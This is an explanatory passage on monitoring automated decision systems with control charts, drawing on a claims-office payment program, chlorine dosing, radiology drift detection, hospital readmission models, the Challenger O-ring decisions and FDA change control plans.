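| Overrides, the share of referred claims on which clerks change the program's answer, normally 17% | After review, within hours or days | Every claim the program paid alone, and errors that clerks overlook |
| Errors in audited payments, normally 2% | After the audit, usually the next day | Small or brief increases, and very rare errors |

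The early figures are only indirect evidence of whether decisions are right. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain that the true answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers track changes in its inputs and predictions instead. The inputs and predictions can shift after a hailstorm even if every payment is correct, or stay steady while the audited error rate rises.

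The number of overrides is hard to interpret because it depends on the clerks as well as the program. A fall could mean that the program has improved or that clerks have stopped checking. The number can also stay the same while both the program and the checking get worse. If the program's errors in the queue rose from 68 to 102 a day while clerks went from catching all of them to catching two thirds, the office would still record 68 overrides a day. Planting known errors in the queue would reveal the change, because the office could count how many of them the clerks caught.

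The formula for proportions would put the limits for referrals at 346 and 454 claims a day. But referrals come in bursts, so the office should calculate these limits from the actual variation between days.

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that an AI agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action or after repeating steps needlessly. Charting only the final answers would miss this, so they recommend also recording the intermediate steps and the tools the agent used.

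Their review covers 94 sources, 57 of them from outside academic publishing, such as company articles. Of the 78 that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live use. A buyer therefore has little evidence that a given tool would catch a real problem in time, though the missing evaluations don't mean the tools fail. Existing tools mostly automate watching for problems and reporting them, while people still do much of the setup, investigation and response. The six people who wrote the 2025 review also worked on this one, so the two are not independent assessments.

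### Control charts for unfamiliar images

The scores from a detector of unfamiliar inputs can be plotted on a control chart. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, several of whom work for the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, combined the two for X-rays and CT scans in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024). Their method uses control charts to track how far each image's features are from familiar ones. It can check one image or a whole stream.

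In the journal version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, the method detected 98.0% of CT images taken in the wrong plane and 98.4% of X-rays that were not of the chest. It detected only 85.4% of children's chest X-rays, which were harder to tell from adults'. But when the researchers simulated a switch from adult to children's X-rays, the chart signalled within a day. A stream of images can provide enough evidence to reveal a change even when the check on single images is less reliable.

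These were large changes that the researchers chose in advance. A new scanner with slightly different contrast would be a harder test. The experiments also did not test whether a diagnostic program would misread the images.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Rechecking works at the claims office because paying a claim does not change whether it was valid. A prediction is harder to judge when acting on it can change the outcome. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, simulated a model that estimates a patient's risk of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the estimate, a clinician decides whether to book a follow-up appointment five days after discharge.

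Suppose, using invented figures, that the model flags 100 patients as high risk, and 60 of them would return without a follow-up. Clinicians book follow-ups for 80 of the 100, chosen at random, and each follow-up halves the patient's risk. Of those 80, 24 return instead of 48. Of the other 20, 12 return, for a total of 36. The model now seems to be right about 36% of the patients it flags instead of 60%, although its predictions are as good as before.

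Clinicians do not assign follow-up appointments at random, so looking only at patients who had no follow-up doesn't help. If clinicians skip the appointment mainly for patients who seem healthy, few of those patients will return, and the model's low-risk predictions will look better than they are.

Hospitals can correct for this by weighting the patients. Someone who had a 25% chance of receiving the care they got counts four times, to stand in for similar patients who received something else. The hospital can set these chances by assigning follow-ups partly at random, or estimate them from clinicians' past choices. Estimating them requires a preliminary period before monitoring. It also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, which nobody can verify. If clinicians trust the model so much that nearly every high-risk patient gets a follow-up,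 there are too few high-risk patients without one for comparison.

Feng and colleagues compared three criteria for deciding that the model has got worse:

| Criterion | What counts as a failure | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Too few of the model's high-risk or low-risk predictions come true | Can be slow when only some patients are affected |
| Accuracy by group | The same, within any group of patients named in advance | Needs more data, and may miss a group nobody named |
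| Overconfidence | Predicted risks are more extreme than real ones in any group | Hard to interpret, and may signal because the model was poorly calibrated from the start |

They applied each criterion to data from ordinary care and to data from partly random follow-ups, giving six cusum-based procedures. They also included a naive chart that ignored the effect of follow-ups. In 12 simulated settings, patients' real risks changed by 10 or 20 percentage points after the first 500 patients. Each procedure had a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

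Among the six, the overconfidence criterion was consistently the best at detecting the change, especially when the change was small or affected few patients. The other two each came second in some settings. The naive chart was the fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because the follow-ups had already lowered the model's apparent accuracy, but it was among the slowest in other settings.

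Randomising follow-up appointments sped up detection when the change affected patients who had an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one, the larger group in ordinary care. Randomising made little difference for the overconfidence criterion, which is useful because it would leave some high-risk patients without an appointment they might need.

The simulation used artificial patients and an artificial model, and it assumed that clinicians in ordinary care followed the model closely. The researchers set the limits to favour the two losing criteria, so the set-up probably doesn't explain the winning criterion's lead. A hospital should still run the comparison with its own patients' characteristics and clinicians' habits before choosing a criterion.

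### When to recalculate limits

Control limits go out of date when the process changes for a good reason. If the water works raises its chlorine target from 1.00 to 1.10 mg/L, 16% of readings will exceed the old upper limit of 1.15, or nearly four a day. Staff should collect a new baseline and recalculate the limits. The same applies when the water works installs a new sensor or the claims office introduces a new policy. In each case, somebody intended the change, knows when it happened and can check that it worked.

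A run of signals with no known cause is a bad reason to recalculate the limits, because new limits would stop the alarms without fixing the fault.

Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend checking regularly whether the baseline still fits, using recent readings that did not cause a signal. They admit that nobody has established how often to check, and suggest that a rise in false alarms could prompt a check. If the recent readings differ from the baseline by too little to matter in practice, staff can leave the limits alone. They describe a company that monitors escalator vibration and expects to revise its system as it adds new escalators, changes its maintenance policy and learns more about vibration. They also mention that the escalators wear out. Wear calls for more caution, because limits recalculated to fit a worn escalator would remove the warning that it needs repair.

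Some charts, called self-starting charts, begin after a few readings and automatically update their estimates after every reading that does not trigger a signal. They are useful when there is no baseline yet, but they depend on accurate early estimates and on strict assumptions that may be impossible to verify. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite advice to study the data properly once there is enough of it.

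Automatic updating is more dangerous when a process deteriorates slowly. Suppose the dosing pump at the water works is already at full speed and is gradually wearing out, so the average chlorine level falls by 0.01 mg/L a week. The software recalculates the limits every Monday from the previous week's readings.

| Week | Average (mg/L) | Recalculated limits | Readings outside them | Readings outside the original limits | Readings below 0.5 mg/L |
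|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.3% | 0.3% | none |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.76–1.06 | 0.3% | 16% | none |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.3% | 84% | none |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.56–0.86 | 0.3% | nearly all | almost none |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.46–0.76 | 0.3% | all | 2% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.36–0.66 | 0.3% | all | 50% |

Each week's average is only a fifth of a standard deviation below the last, so the chart signals about every 13 days instead of every 15, a difference no operator would notice. With the original limits, the chart would have been signalling about every two days by week 5. The separate alarm at 0.5 mg/L still works, but it starts to sound only after about 35 weeks, when the plant has used up nearly all of its safety margin.

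Fixed limits cause false alarms when a change is permanent and harmless. Repair prices rise every year, so a chart of average payments with fixed limits would eventually signal every day. The office can divide payments by an index of repair prices and chart the result, which removes the effect of rising prices and leaves any other drift visible. Staff who do recalculate the limits should also keep the first baseline and record the total distance from it. At the water works, requiring a new investigation before moving the average more than 0.10 mg/L from the first baseline would have stopped the automatic updates by week 11.

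### The Challenger launch decision

People can move a baseline by judgement as well as by arithmetic. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Her book studies the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, but hot gas escaped through it.

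The design of the space shuttle's booster joints did not allow for any gas damage to the rings that sealed them. Engineers first found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They concluded that the joint had enough margin and a backup ring, and classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. On a flight in January 1985, gas eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Because a ring in a test had failed only when cut through a full radius, officials said there was a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected that any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

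Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules as they did this. They held reviews, wrote down their reasons and sent them up the hierarchy. Each decision looked like a small step from the one before, and each safe return seemed to confirm it. But 24 successful flights were weak evidence, because by the same calculation as for a clean audit, they are compatible with a disaster rate of up to 12% per flight.

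On the evening before the launch, near-freezing temperatures were forecast, and engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting until it was at least 53 °F (12 °C). NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers then overruled them. The discussion centred on past flights with damaged rings, and those flights had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission later counted all the flights and found ring damage on three of the 20 at 66 °F or above and on all four at 63 °F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about 1 in 300. Much of the evidence was in the undamaged flights, and at the claims office much of it is likewise in the claims that nobody refers to a clerk.

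The engineers' objection shows that not everyone had come to accept the damage. The commission put more weight than Vaughan did on poor communication and pressure to launch on schedule, and these explanations can all be partly true. Hindsight also makes the pattern look clearer than it was, since organisations accept many small anomalies that never lead to an accident. Even so, staff can check at the time whether their only argument for accepting an unexplained result is that nothing bad followed the last one. If it is, they have no grounds for moving the limit.

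### A procedure for changing the range

Widening a range should take more evidence than narrowing it, because a range that is too wide can produce errors that nobody sees. Suppose the claims office wants its program to pay claims for electric bicycles. The program got 10 of the first 50 wrong, an error rate of 20%, far above the break-even rate of 7%, so engineers retrain it on the clerks' decisions.

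The office then runs a trial in which the program only recommends. Clerks decide every bicycle claim and record their own answer before they see the program's. The office decides in advance that the program will pass if it makes no more than five errors in 150 new claims, which would show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 7%. A program with a true error rate of 2% would pass about nine times in ten. At 50 claims a day, the office could finish in three days, but it would be better to pick the 150 claims from several months because a single storm or busy garage could skew three days of claims.

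A named person then approves the change, preferably someone whose bonus does not depend on how many claims the program pays. The record could read:

> 14 September: The program may pay electric bicycle claims up to $2,000. The evidence is 150 claims from May to August, with 4 errors against a pass mark of 5. Since the first range, one new type of claim has been added and the confidence threshold has not changed. The head of claims approved this permission, which ends on 14 March unless she renews it. Switching off the bicycle rule reverses it.

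The end date means somebody has to look at the evidence again, even if nothing has gone wrong. For the first few weeks, clerks should also audit a larger share of the bicycle payments.

Narrowing the range should be quick. Any clerk who sees something wrong should be able to send a type of claim back to staff that afternoon, without first proving there is a problem. If the daily audit finds seven or more errors in 100 payments, the office can stop automatic payment for the affected claims and investigate afterwards. A mistaken stop costs $8 per review. After any stop, the office has to go through the full procedure before it widens the range again, or people will treat each stop as a brief interruption.

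An office that narrows the range quickly still needs to limit how far it goes. If the office cut automatic payments from 1,600 to 1,200 a day, referrals would double to 100 an hour, and five clerks can handle only 60. Withdrawing one type of claim from automatic payment is usually better than tightening the threshold for all of them.

### Change control plans for medical software

In the US, a company that sells AI-enabled medical software can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a set of future changes in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), FDA's current guidance, recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then make those changes without a new submission for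 each one.

The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), said that a device would generally become "adulterated and misbranded" under US law if the company departed from its plan, for example by releasing an update that missed its performance criteria. FDA could then seize the device or seek a court order. The guidance is not binding, but the law sets these penalties.

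IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of regulators, sets out similar principles for countries that adopt such plans. Changes must stay within the software's original intended use. The company states in advance its numerical acceptance criteria and how it will avoid releasing a change that fails them. It also tracks versions of the plan. A revised plan will probably need a new authorisation, though some countries may allow minor revisions without one.

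These rules make it harder for a company to change the standard after seeing the results. They also address slow deterioration. If each update only had to come within one percentage point of the previous version's accuracy, ten updates could all pass and still lose ten points in total. IMDRF expects changed software to keep meeting the performance requirements of the version that the regulator authorised, and expects companies to assess changes both individually and together. Similarly, when a company seeks US clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one that has a change plan, the law requires the comparison to use the version from before any changes under that plan.

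A plan covers changes the company makes to its software. A hospital's patients and scanners can change while the software stays the same, so somebody still has to monitor the software's performance.

Few companies have used these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found authorised plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The researchers called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspected unidentified barriers. Some companies may have had no major changes to plan. FDA's separate guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life is still a draft from January 2025. The agency aims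 to finalise it in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.
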